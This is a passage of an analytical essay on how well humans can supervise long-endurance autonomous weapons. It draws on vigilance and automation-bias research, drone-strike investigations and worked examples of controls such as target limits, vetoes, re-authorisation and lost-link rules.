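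Persistence can worsen this bias because longer surveillance gives a team more ambiguous events to misread. Suppose a team starts with a 10% suspicion that a driver is a bomber, and then sees six ambiguous events, such as a stop, a bag or a jug. If the team treats each event as twice as likely for a bomber as for an aid worker, Bayes' rule raises the suspicion to 88%. After twelve such events, it exceeds 99%. But if an aid worker would do each of these things just as often, the events are not evidence either way, and the suspicion should still be 10%.

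Something similar seems to have happened in Kabul. Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike*, which draws on New York Times reporting, says analysts wrongly concluded that a package in the car contained explosives. A man loading containers into a car outside an aid office looks suspicious mainly to someone who has already been told to look for a white Corolla carrying a bomb. The Times had sued to obtain 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023).

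The invented example leaves out evidence that would point to innocence. Watching a driver pray at home with his family every evening for two weeks, or call at the same food depot every morning, would lower the suspicion of any team willing to count it. "Pattern of life" surveillance is meant to supply such evidence. So the length of the watch matters less than whether it is likely to reveal something that an innocent person would do and an attacker would not. Said's three published recommendations were procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike, rather than longer surveillance.

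Said was sympathetic to the strike team, pointing out that he had studied the data for weeks while they had only hours to take it in and decide, as Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports. He told reporters that the failure was "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", as Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports his view that the team's interpretation of the intelligence was flawed. Flawed interpretation fits the timeline better than a lack of drones or data.

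Said also warned repeatedly against drawing lessons about the wider drone programme from a "very unique" strike, made quickly and under a severe threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* replies that his own account raises deep questions about the programme's methods. Said is right that one strike cannot establish an error rate. But the Uruzgan strike, eleven years earlier, involved different aircraft and a different kind of mission, and it failed in much the same way. Decision-makers had hours of video, formed a strong belief early and did not take the children there into account. The two cases show that the problem is not unique to Kabul, but they are too few to show how common it is.

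### Do dynamic strikes harm more civilians than planned ones?

The Uruzgan and Kabul strikes were dynamic, but the Minab strike was planned and killed more than four times as many people as the other two together. Just Security traces the Minab error to a classification from when the school building belonged to the neighbouring naval base. Planners had weeks to check that file. Famous disasters are a poor sample for comparing the dangers of dynamic and planned strikes, because nobody investigates successful strikes as carefully.

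A proper comparison would take each kind of strike and divide the number that harmed civilians by the total number. Even then, the places and circumstances of the strikes might explain the difference. Suppose a strike has a 10% chance of harming civilians in a village and a 2% chance in open country, whether or not staff planned it.

| Kind of strike | In villages | In open country | Strikes that harm civilians |
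|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dynamic strikes | 80 | 20 | 8.4 |
| 100 deliberate strikes | 20 | 80 | 3.6 |

Dynamic strikes appear more than twice as dangerous as deliberate ones here, only because more of them take place in villages. In real wars, either kind could be more dangerous. Troops under fire call for dynamic strikes wherever they are fighting, while planners can choose the hour and angle of a deliberate strike. But planners also send the largest bombs against headquarters in cities, and a drone crew can cancel a dynamic strike when a family walks into view.

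Researchers would therefore need to compare strikes in similar places, with similar weapons and under similar threats. They would also need to separate dynamic strikes that followed ten minutes of observation from those that followed ten hours. Without that distinction, a study could find that dynamic strikes are more dangerous but not whether persistence had made them better or worse.

Military records might not settle the matter even with a good design, since the party that carries out a strike is often the one that counts the dead. In Kabul, analysts reported within minutes that the missile might have killed civilians, and within three hours concluded that at least three children were dead, according to the New York Times account that Truthout quotes. Officials meanwhile told the public there were "no indications" of civilian harm. Days later, General Mark Milley, the most senior American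 officer, still called the attack a "righteous strike". Central Command changed its assessment about three weeks after the strike, which had hit a capital city full of journalists. A loitering munition that destroys its own camera on a remote road, with no other drone overhead, would leave far less evidence for correcting a false account.

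## How well can a person supervise weapons for hours?

The teams in Uruzgan and Kabul always had something to watch. A person who supervises a long autonomous search mostly has nothing to do, because the software does the searching and only occasionally raises an alert. The supervisor must stay ready for hours, then judge within a minute or two whether the software is right. Psychologists have studied how people stay attentive through long waits since the 1940s, but they know less about how well people make the judgment that follows.

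### Why people miss rare signals

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching a screen for small blips. They had long training and good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth received an official commission in 1943 to find out why.

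In Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a hand move around a dial in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. According to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events during a watch the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A supervisor who took no breaks on a six-hour mission would therefore do most of the watching after the decline.

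A fall of this size can matter more than it seems to. If a supervisor catches 90% of the software's mistakes at first and 80% later, the share that gets through doubles from 10% to 20%.

The effect of a lapse also depends on the supervisor's role. If every strike needs approval, a supervisor who overlooks an alert will probably only miss a target, as the radar operators missed submarines. If strikes go ahead unless someone vetoes them, the same lapse lets a mistaken strike go ahead.

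Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of studies, many of which use signal detection theory. This theory distinguishes a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from the background) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting one). In the 1960s, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report signals during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people became worse at telling signals from the background. Klein and Feltmate add that some people may look away or daydream. The remedy depends on the cause, because a commander could tell a reluctant supervisor to use the veto on weaker evidence, but that would not help one who was daydreaming.

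Most of these tests used one simple signal on one display, and the results for more complicated tasks conflict. National Academies Press describes an experiment in which people watched three displays at once and got worse from the first signal onward. In other experiments, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. Supervising several weapons could resemble either kind of task, so the clock test is better evidence that supervisors will miss signals than of how many they will miss.

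### Four drones for four hours

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested a task closer to drone control. Participants supervised simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, each person had four drones and chose areas for them to search. When a drone found a target, the participant used a colour code to label it hostile or friendly, and ordered a drone to fire if it was hostile. The researchers filmed the participants to see when they were watching the screen.

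Participants in the simulation spent almost half the time distracted by reading, checking their phones or fetching snacks. The simulation required their input only 5% of the time, but most of them kept themselves busy with it for 11%. The top scorer paid attention for most of the session. The second-best scored only 1% lower while distracted for almost a third of the session, because he switched back to the screen often enough to give input when the system required it. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

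*Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control* (Hart, 2010), a thesis that Cummings supervised, reports similar findings. Participants' attention to the screen fell from hour to hour. Those who paid more attention generally performed better, but a low workload did not always reduce performance.

These results do not show that a supervisor can safely read a book between alerts. The colour code made targets easy to identify, so the experiment mainly tested whether people returned to the screen in time. It did not test whether they could tell a water tanker from a missile launcher on poor infrared video. The scoring rewarded participants for finding and destroying targets, so they had no reason to look for a child near one.

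### What shift work does to drone crews

Long missions also wear people out over weeks and months. MIT News reports that crews of the Predator, an older armed American drone, worked shifts of up to 12 hours. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, quotes an interview in which a Predator pilot described "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake".

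Between 2009 and 2011, US Air Force researchers surveyed more than 800 pilots and sensor operators of the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 46% of the Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress, as did 44% of Global Hawk pilots and 48% of Global Hawk sensor operators. The main causes were long hours, frequent shift changes, too few staff and the "mind numbing" work of watching sensor feeds. The Global Hawk carries no weapons, so firing them cannot explain its crews' stress, which supports the researchers' emphasis on hours and monotony.

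Changing crews' shifts does not necessarily solve the problem of fatigue. Investigators at the Naval Postgraduate School surveyed Predator crews in December 2006, after an earlier study had found severe fatigue. They reported that the results "were essentially unchanged" and showed a "pervasive problem with chronic fatigue", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. AviationPros' *Fatigue* describes what appears to be the same follow-up, a survey of 66 crew members one year after their unit changed its schedule.

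These surveys measure how tired people say they are. *Cognitive Performance Analysis of Deployed US Army Unmanned Aerial Surveillance Operators* measures performance more directly, following nine soldiers through a 90-day deployment with daily sleep records and cognitive tests. The sample is small, however, and a reaction-time test is very different from a decision to strike. It is reasonable to expect tired crews to make more mistakes, but the surveys can't be used to estimate how often they misjudge targets in, for example, the sixth hour of a shift.

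### Understanding the situation again after an alert

An alert may get a supervisor's attention in a second, but understanding what is happening takes longer. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a person supervising an autonomous system needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a communication link. A supervisor who has lost track of the situation must use some of the available time to understand it again before intervening.

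Suppose, using invented times, that an autonomous weapon will strike one minute after an alert unless a supervisor vetoes the strike. The supervisor takes five seconds to turn to the screen and 15 to work out which weapon raised the alert and what its camera shows. Checking the map, the last intelligence report and the position of friendly troops takes another 30. That leaves ten seconds of the one-minute warning to decide and, if necessary, send the veto.

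Recovery time depends on how much has changed and how much the supervisor still remembers, so there is no standard figure. A supervisor who looked away from one weapon for two minutes has little to catch up on, but one who took over twenty weapons from the previous shift may have to read the log to learn why one of them is in a particular valley.

Vigilance experiments record only whether people notice a signal and how quickly they respond, often by pressing a button. A fast response may not mean that someone is paying close attention. Cummings and colleagues write that reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours, as did participants' ability to maintain attention. Taken literally, this means people responded faster while paying less attention, but the wording is ambiguous.

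Watts told the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that as air defence systems became more automated, their operators went from actively controlling them to passively supervising them. At times, the operators appeared to have lost track of the situation and of how the system was making targeting decisions. A supervisor who has never understood those decisions cannot come to understand them within a minute.

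### Accepting the machine's answer

A supervisor who is awake and has enough time may still accept the software's suggestions without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both on 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether a pictured military aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures that hid some or all of the identifying features, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

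In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied at random whether the suggestion was correct. They also varied whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, and more often when the pictures were harder or the adviser was said to be well tested. They followed humans more often than algorithms when the adviser was well tested, but algorithms more often when the adviser was still in training. People who had done well in practice changed their answers less often. With advice from AI, those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

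The estimated chance of switching to follow the AI was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The drop to 16% is less certain because few participants scored near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both factual questions about AI completely correctly.

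The 23% includes switches from a wrong answer to a right one, which good advice should produce, so it is not a rate of automation bias. The figure also covers rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who then had little reason to switch, so people probably switched more often when the adviser disagreed.

Participants in this experiment also made their own judgment before they saw the advice. Someone reviewing a weapon's alerts usually sees an object that the software has already marked as a target, and may never form an independent view. The bias could then be stronger than in the experiment.

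Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public as participants by arguing that the task was simple and that fairly junior personnel would do it in real operations. This is plausible for the direction of the effects, but less so for their size. Trained crews know their equipment, and doing better during practice made participants rely less on advice. Crews also face consequences that a survey cannot reproduce, which could make them more careful or more anxious to act.

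Automation can mislead professional crews despite their training. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents that killed three people in 2003 and involved the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Faulty automated identification and an established practice of relying on the automated settings both contributed. The accidents do not show how often automation misleads crews.

A more useful experiment would have experienced crews use realistic video to review the software's target suggestions for several hours, with a known share of the suggestions being wrong. No public experiment of that kind seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. In Gulf News' *Autonomous Weapons and AI* (2026), Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks what supervision would stop an operator from becoming "a rubber stamp for the machine's recommendations".

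### How many weapons can one person handle?

So far, the supervisor has mostly had too little to do. Adding weapons solves that problem but can soon leave the supervisor with too much to do. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2013), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, expected that one person could control several different vehicles at once in future systems, reversing the usual ratio of operators to vehicles. They studied how an operator's workload and performance changed when the automation produced new plans more often.

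Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles one person can handle the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, how long a vehicle can run without attention, and the interaction time, how long the person needs to deal with it:

Fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

While one vehicle runs on its own, the person can attend to the others. If each drone can run for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of work, one person can handle five.

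In the earlier example of a search among look-alikes, each weapon raised 1.2 alerts an hour, or one every 50 minutes. If a proper review takes three minutes, the weapon runs alone for the other 47. The fan-out is 1 + 47/3, or about 16.7, so in theory one person could handle 16 weapons. Twenty weapons would raise 24 alerts an hour, which would take 72 minutes to review. One reviewer would fall 12 minutes further behind every hour, and after five hours a new alert would wait an hour.

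With two reviewers, each would be busy 60% of the time, but alerts could still have to wait because they do not arrive at regular intervals. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that alerts arrive at random and that review times vary widely around an average of three minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Time each spends reviewing | Alerts that have to wait | Alerts that wait more than three minutes |
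|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than the time available | Nearly all | Nearly all, as the queue keeps growing |
| 2 | 60% | 45% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 14% | 2% |
| 4 | 30% | 4% | Under 1% |

If reviewers need one more minute per alert to recover their understanding of the situation, the work rises to 96 minutes an hour. Two reviewers would then be busy 80% of the time, and more than half of the alerts would wait longer than three minutes. By then, a truck may have driven away, or the weapon may already have struck if it was set to strike unless someone vetoed it.

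Real alerts would probably cluster more than the formula assumes. Twenty weapons with the same software may all mistake the same kind of tractor for a launcher, or all make more mistakes as the light fades, so the reviewers would be busiest when the software was least reliable.

Even with a human in the loop, the quality of the reviews matters as much as their speed. In the original example, nine of the 24 alerts are right and 15 are wrong. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of the right ones. If they also approve 10% of the wrong ones, they authorize about eight right strikes and 1.5 wrong ones each hour. If automation bias or haste leads them to approve half of the wrong ones, they authorize 7.5 wrong strikes an hour, almost as many as right ones.

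Fan-out is therefore a poor measure of control. A designer can raise it by making each weapon prompt the operator less often, and if the weapons never prompt the operator, fan-out has no limit. The formula shows how many vehicles a person can keep running, but not how well that person understands what the vehicles are doing.

### Do rotation, teams, test alerts and better displays help?

Supporters of human supervision can reply that these failures come from poor working arrangements, which an armed force can change. There is good evidence that breaks help. Klein and Feltmate report that in Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or even a telephone call reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline.

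Rotation is already normal in drone units. In an article on the Iran war, Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that Reaper crews work in shifts "so they don't face excessive fatigue". However, the earlier surveys found that crews who worked in shifts were still exhausted. Shifts keep one person from having to work for 24 hours, but they don't prevent poor sleep or boredom.

Rotation also requires many people. Keeping two reviewers on duty at all times, with each alternating half an hour of work and half an hour of rest, takes four people per shift and twelve per day, not counting cover for leave. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the US government's audit office, found that the Air Force had not met its staffing targets for drone pilots and sensor operators. The crew can also lose track of some of the situation at each handover, so frequent rotation works best when the next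 person has already been following the mission.

A second reviewer or a second software check helps most when it is independent of the first. Two people who see the same clip with the same software label are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

The evidence for regular prompts is weaker. Mkrtchyan and colleagues gave nine MIT students two four-hour sessions, each with four simulated vehicles. In one session, doorbell-like chimes sounded to bring the students' attention back to the screen. Scores were slightly lower with the chimes, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some students did not understand why the system was prompting them when they were already working with it.

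The students were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with about 44% in Hart's experiment, so most had little need for a reminder. The most distracted student scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them. However, his own score was lower with the chimes, perhaps because he heard them in his first session. One such case cannot show that the chimes helped.

A realistic test alert, such as a false target that the supervisor has to reject, might work better than a chime. National Academies Press reports that people detect more signals when signals are more frequent, and that people who train with frequent signals still do better later. But Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which more frequent signals increased false reports as well as correct ones. Frequent practice targets might therefore make supervisors more likely to mistake a tractor for a target.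 Practice look-alikes and civilians would make them more cautious, but they would also miss more real targets.

Feedback also helped in Mackworth's experiments. A reviewer can get immediate feedback on a test alert, but often not on a real strike, because the munition destroys its camera when it hits.

Displays can make signals harder to miss. People detect more signals when they can both see and hear them, and when the signals stay visible for longer, up to about four seconds. Devitt suggests leaving out the uneventful hours and drawing a person's attention to change or ambiguity. Her example is the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat that runs by itself but switches to remote control when, for instance, it has to avoid a collision.

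Displays that alert supervisors only when something changes can reduce the boredom of watching an empty sea, but they can also make supervisors more dependent on the software they are supposed to check. The software determines what counts as a change, so if it does not recognise a bus as important, the supervisor may never see the bus.

The evidence supports short watches, real rest and enough reviewers to prevent a queue. It supports prompts and selective displays less strongly. None of these measures gives reviewers information the sensor has not collected.

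### What a supervisor can judge from a short video clip

A rested reviewer who receives a clear 15-second clip with each alert can see whether the object is a truck or a bus, whether it is moving, and whether anyone is standing in the open beside it. The reviewer can also check the location against the approved search area and reject an obvious mistake, such as a tractor that the software has marked as a launcher. This could prevent many wrong strikes, since most alerts in the example are false.

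The same clip cannot show who is inside a vehicle or a house, whether a man carrying a container is a fighter or an aid worker, or whether his behavior is normal for him. A building that fighters used yesterday may look the same after a family has moved back in. For such targets the reviewer needs newer intelligence or a much longer watch, though even hours of video did not reveal who was in the car in Kabul.

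A clip also shows only what was in the frame when the camera recorded it. In the minute a weapon might take to reach the target, a bus travelling at 50 km/h can cover more than 800 metres. It could be well outside the picture when the reviewer approves the strike and beside the truck when the weapon hits. A reviewer might see the bus coming if they can keep watching and call off the attack until the last seconds, but not if they approve the clip and move on to the next alert.

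## Which controls preserve human judgement on a long mission, and where do they fail?

Human review of alerts is only one safeguard, and it can fail when the reviewer tires or the radio link breaks. People can also set limits on what a weapon may do before launching it, or keep civilians out of its way. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, groups the controls into three types: limits on the weapon, control of the environment where it operates, and interaction between people and the machine.

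The report drew on a 2019 workshop where experts worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination of controls suited every mission, but most missions seemed to need controls from all three groups. Boulanin and colleagues wanted the strictest limits for weapons that operate for long periods, because people may surrender or civilians may arrive while the weapon is still searching.

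| Control | Doubt it addresses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on target type | What the object is | A profile that few other objects match |
| Limit on area | What the object is, and who is near it | Good information about where the target is |
| Limit on time | Whether the information is still true | A safe way to stop |
| Limit on number of strikes | None, but it caps the damage | A count that covers every weapon in the operation |
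| Keeping civilians out | What the object is, and who is near it | Control of the ground, sea or airspace |
| Approval or veto | What the object is, and who is near it | A link, enough time and an attentive person |
| Re-authorisation | Whether the target is still there and still lawful | New intelligence and a link |
| Recall | Anything people learn after launch | A link that works at that moment |
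| Self-deactivation | Whether the information is still true | A mechanism that works without a link |

The earlier example shows roughly how much each control helps. In it, a drone searches 300 square km for one target among 150 look-alikes and strikes at its first alert. With no controls, it has a 62% chance of making a wrong strike within six hours, and 37.5% of its strikes are right.

### Limits on the weapon

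Designers can narrow a target profile so that fewer objects match it. Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, illustrates this with mines in its 2019 discussion paper *Target Profiles*. A weight of 10 kg might set off an anti-personnel mine, while an anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kg. The higher threshold protects most people on foot, but a bus carrying passengers would still set off the mine.

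A narrower profile may also miss more real targets. Suppose it cuts recognition of the target from 90% to 60%, but cuts the misreading of look-alikes from 1% to 0.2%. The share of correct strikes rises to 67%. Over six hours, the weapon's chance of hitting its target rises from 37% to 62%, because it is less likely to destroy itself on something else first. Over half an hour, that chance falls from 17% to 13%. An attacker therefore gives up least by using a strict profile on long missions.

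Even a narrow profile contains only what a sensor can measure. Some participants in the Geneva talks have suggested adding a second profile of things that should stop an attack, such as an ambulance. Article 36 objects that civilians would then have to identify themselves to the software, and that commanders might start using the weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided. Staff can also load a list of schools and hospitals that the weapon must not strike, but any errors in the underlying records will carry over to the list. Because its file was outdated, the school in Minab might not have been on such a list.

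Limiting the search area works well if staff know roughly where the target is. If a new report places the target somewhere within 75 square km, and the weapon may search only there, 71% of strikes are right. If staff instead halve the original area without knowing which half contains the target, the share of right strikes over six hours falls to 27%, because half of all missions now search ground with no target in it. Excluding places with many look-alikes makes more sense. If a town covers a tenth of the area but contains half of the look-alikes, excluding it raises the share to 49%, even allowing for the one-in-ten chance that the target is in the town. Any such boundary also depends on accurate navigation, which is harder where an enemy jams satellite signals.

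A time limit reduces the number of strikes more than it improves their accuracy. Cutting the mission from six hours to half an hour lowers the chance of a wrong strike from 62% to 28%, but the share of strikes that are right stays at 37.5%. The limit improves accuracy if the target may leave. If the target leaves after two hours on average, 35% of strikes are right on a half-hour mission, compared with 27% on a six-hour one.

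A time limit can cover only part of the flight. Article 36 points out that a weapon may fly for longer than its sensors are allowed to trigger an attack. A drone could take two hours to reach a valley and then search for only thirty minutes. The thirty-minute limit would protect people along the route, but it would not control the age of the intelligence, which would already be two hours old when the search began.

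A limit on the number of strikes matters most for aircraft that carry several missiles. If there is no target in the area, a drone that carries four missiles and fires at every alert would make about 3.4 wrong strikes in six hours on average. A limit of one strike would prevent most of those strikes, although the one it allowed would still be wrong. The limit does little if it applies only to each weapon separately, because a hundred single-use munitions could still make a hundred wrong strikes.

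### Keeping civilians out of the area

Armed forces can also change the environment in which the weapon operates. At sea and in the air they can declare a zone closed to civilian traffic, and on land they can put up fences and warning signs. If such measures removed all but 30 of the 150 look-alikes in the example, 75% of strikes would be right, even if the software did not improve.

An attacker seldom controls the ground where a long search takes place. A weapon searches a valley for hours because the enemy holds it, so the attacker cannot fence off the valley to keep civilians out. Even if the civilians left, decoys and destroyed military vehicles would remain.

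Where fences are possible, they have to last as long as the weapon is active. Article 36 notes that fences around minefields have decayed and soldiers guarding the minefields have had to flee, while the mines stayed active. It also cautions that warning civilians can shift responsibility onto them, because they are then expected to stay away. A farmer who enters a closed zone to feed animals is still a civilian, so Boulanin and colleagues insist that closing a zone does not relieve the user of the duty to judge each attack.

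### Approval and veto

When a weapon can strike only with a person's approval, the result depends on how well that person separates true alerts from false ones. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of false alerts and mistakenly rejects 5% of true ones. The share of strikes that are right rises from 37.5% to 74%, and the chance of a wrong strike within six hours falls from 62% to 25%. A reviewer who rejects only 40% of false alerts raises the share to just 49%. These rejection rates are invented, but a rested person with clear video and a tired one who trusts the software might differ by about this much.

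When a mission has no target, even the better reviewer lets through enough false alerts to give the weapon a 59% chance of a wrong strike within six hours, compared with 99% without a reviewer. Limiting the search to half an hour would cut the 59% to 7%. Human review works well with limits on the weapon because a shorter search gives even a good reviewer fewer chances to make a mistake.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that if a person only rubber-stamps the software's choice, the weapon is in effect an autonomous one "masquerading as remote-controlled". By that standard, a weapon under human control in the first hour of a shift could be autonomous by the eighth if its operator has begun to approve the software's choices as a formality.

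The same reviewer gives the same protection with a veto, as long as every alert reaches them in time. Suppose they review only half the alerts in time, because they are busy or the link keeps dropping out. If strikes require approval, the weapon doesn't act on unreviewed alerts, so it strikes less often, but 74% of its strikes are still right. Under a veto, the unreviewed strikes go ahead and the share drops to 49%. A good reviewer with a veto and an unreliable link is therefore no better than a poor reviewer whose approval is required.

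A veto is therefore a weak safeguard on a long mission, but it can make sense for a short one. A ship's crew facing a dozen incoming missiles may not have time to approve each shot, and few other objects over open sea look like missiles. A drone searching for a parked truck rarely faces that kind of emergency.

Both controls require more people than the fan-out formula suggests. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

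People needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

Under Murphy and Burke's staffing rule, four drones with one payload each would need nine people: one per drone, one per payload and a safety officer. Murphy and Burke wanted enough people to notice when something was going wrong. Extra people help only if each has a clear task, such as watching the target or its surroundings. Otherwise, everyone may assume that somebody else is checking.

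The link can also be too slow. Boulanin and colleagues say the delay between a person's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. A delay of a minute could make a last-second veto useless.

### Permission that expires

Re-authorisation means that permission to strike lapses unless a person renews it. It is based on the ICRC's statement to states in March 2019, quoted by Article 36, that the judgements behind an attack must be reasonably close to it in time and that planning assumptions must stay valid until the attack takes place. The interval between renewals should depend on how fast the information ages. A report on a warship at sea may justify a longer interval than a report on fighters in a house.

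The next table assumes that the target leaves after two hours on average and the mission lasts up to six hours. "Renewal" means that once an hour someone learns whether the target is still in the area, and ends the mission if it is not. The "good reviewer" rejects 80% of false alerts.

| Controls | Chance of a right strike | Chance of a wrong strike | Share of strikes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
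| None | 26% | 73% | 27% |
| Half-hour limit | 15% | 28% | 35% |
| Hourly renewal | 26% | 55% | 33% |
| Good reviewer | 40% | 38% | 51% |
| Good reviewer and hourly renewal | 40% | 18% | 69% |

Hourly renewal prevents about a quarter of the wrong strikes without preventing any right ones, because it ends only missions that can no longer succeed. A half-hour limit prevents more wrong strikes, but it also ends many missions while the target is still there.

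Renewal is also limited, because it doesn't remove the look-alikes. Even if someone could confirm at every moment that the target was still in the area, only 37.5% of strikes would be right. The last row is so much better than the others because a reviewer addresses mistaken identity, while renewal addresses only old intelligence.

Renewing permission reduces the chance of a wrong strike only if the officer has new information. If the officer renews every hour based only on the original report, the chance stays at 73%. A useful rule would therefore require the officer to name the new evidence, and would let permission lapse if there was none. Commanders would dislike this rule because they send long-endurance weapons to places where new evidence is scarce.

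With recall, the weapon keeps its permission until someone withdraws it, so the mission continues if nobody acts or the message doesn't arrive, whereas with re-authorisation the mission would end in both cases. This difference matters most when contact fails.

### When contact fails

The ICRC calls supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off, an absolute minimum for autonomous weapons, and adds that even this is "no panacea". Jamming can prevent operators from supervising the weapon or switching it off mid-mission. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times.

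Some drones stay in contact with a person through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and others relay one another's signals. The cable is of little use for a long search, since a drone circling at 100 km/h for six hours would need 600 km of it. Relays suit longer flights better, but they need other drones nearby for the whole mission.

Another response is to let software finish the attack. Wood and colleagues cite the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones, which advertises a module for "precise targeting even if communication is lost". Hindustan Times reports that Ukraine's defence ministry claimed a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes between the start of 2026 and September. In tests that month, a drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. If a person has marked the vehicle, the software preserves that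 decision through the last seconds of the flight. It does not help if the weapon loses contact in the second hour of a search, before anyone has marked a target.

A crew may also turn off the link when nobody is jamming it, because a radio transmission can reveal the operator's location. This is a harder problem for human control than jamming. Even with a radio that resists jamming better, a crew that transmits every few minutes for six hours would still be in danger.

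Someone has to decide before launch what the weapon will do when the link fails, and each option puts different people at risk. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with drone swarms in civil emergencies, includes what the system will do when the link fails among the questions to ask about any such system.

| Lost-link behaviour | What happens | Who bears most of the risk |
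|---|---|---|
| Continue | The weapon keeps searching and may strike | People near anything that matches the profile |
| Wait | It circles without striking until contact returns or the fuel runs out | The troops who needed the strike, and people below if it falls |
| Return | It flies back to a set place | The troops who needed the strike, and the crew who receive an armed weapon |
| Deactivate | It disarms, lands or destroys itself | The troops who needed the strike, and people who are under it or find it later |

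It is easy to build a drone that continues its mission without its controller, because the plan is already on board. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a test flight of an unarmed drone in which researchers deliberately killed the program that had started the mission. For about four minutes the drone followed only its stored plan, reaching four more points on its route. A replacement program rejoined when the mission was 96% complete. This behaviour is desirable in a survey drone, but an armed drone that did the same might strike something during those four minutes.

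The other behaviours are safer for civilians near a look-alike, but they do not remove the danger. Many loitering munitions cannot land, so they may be unable to return, and waiting ends in a crash. A self-destruct charge may injure people below, and if it fails, it leaves a live warhead on the ground. If 2% of these charges fail, a force that launches 500 munitions and strikes with none of them will leave about ten live warheads behind.

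Military commanders can object that these behaviours reward jamming, since an enemy who breaks the link also stops the attack. This is a real drawback, but with "continue" the same jamming removes the reviewer and leaves the weapon to strike at its first alert, which endangers civilians near the enemy's vehicles. Boulanin and colleagues observe that a weapon needs less supervision on its way to an area than when it is armed and searching. A compromise would therefore be to let the weapon continue its flight without a link but withdraw its permission to strike.

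*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a way to combine these rules, using the example of a fictional rescue drone in the mountains. Before launch, the drone receives limits it can check itself, and it refuses any manoeuvre outside them whether or not it has a link. Its authority lapses at limits set in the mission plan. If someone withdraws that authority earlier, the order takes effect only when the drone is next in contact. The paper leaves lethal weapons to later work, but the same delay would apply to them. Suppose a weapon makes contact every two hours and loses its permission after three hours without contact. At 12:05, five minutes after a contact, staff learn that the target has gone. They cannot stop the weapon until 14:00, and if that contact fails, it may strike until 15:00. The time before permission lapses is therefore the longest a weapon can remain authorised after a recall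 is ordered, and a commander should choose it with that in mind.

### Under water

Contact is hardest to maintain underwater, even without enemy interference. Radio waves fade within a short distance in salt water. Sound travels much further, but it carries little data, other vessels can hear it, and at about 1.5 km a second it takes more than a minute to cover 100 km. An uncrewed submarine can exchange more information by coming close to the surface and raising an antenna, but this makes it easier to detect.

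An armed autonomous submarine could still come up before each attack, send a recording and request permission. The wait might be acceptable on a slow mission against a ship at anchor, but a moving vessel might be gone before the answer arrived, so a navy would be tempted to give permission before the submarine left port.

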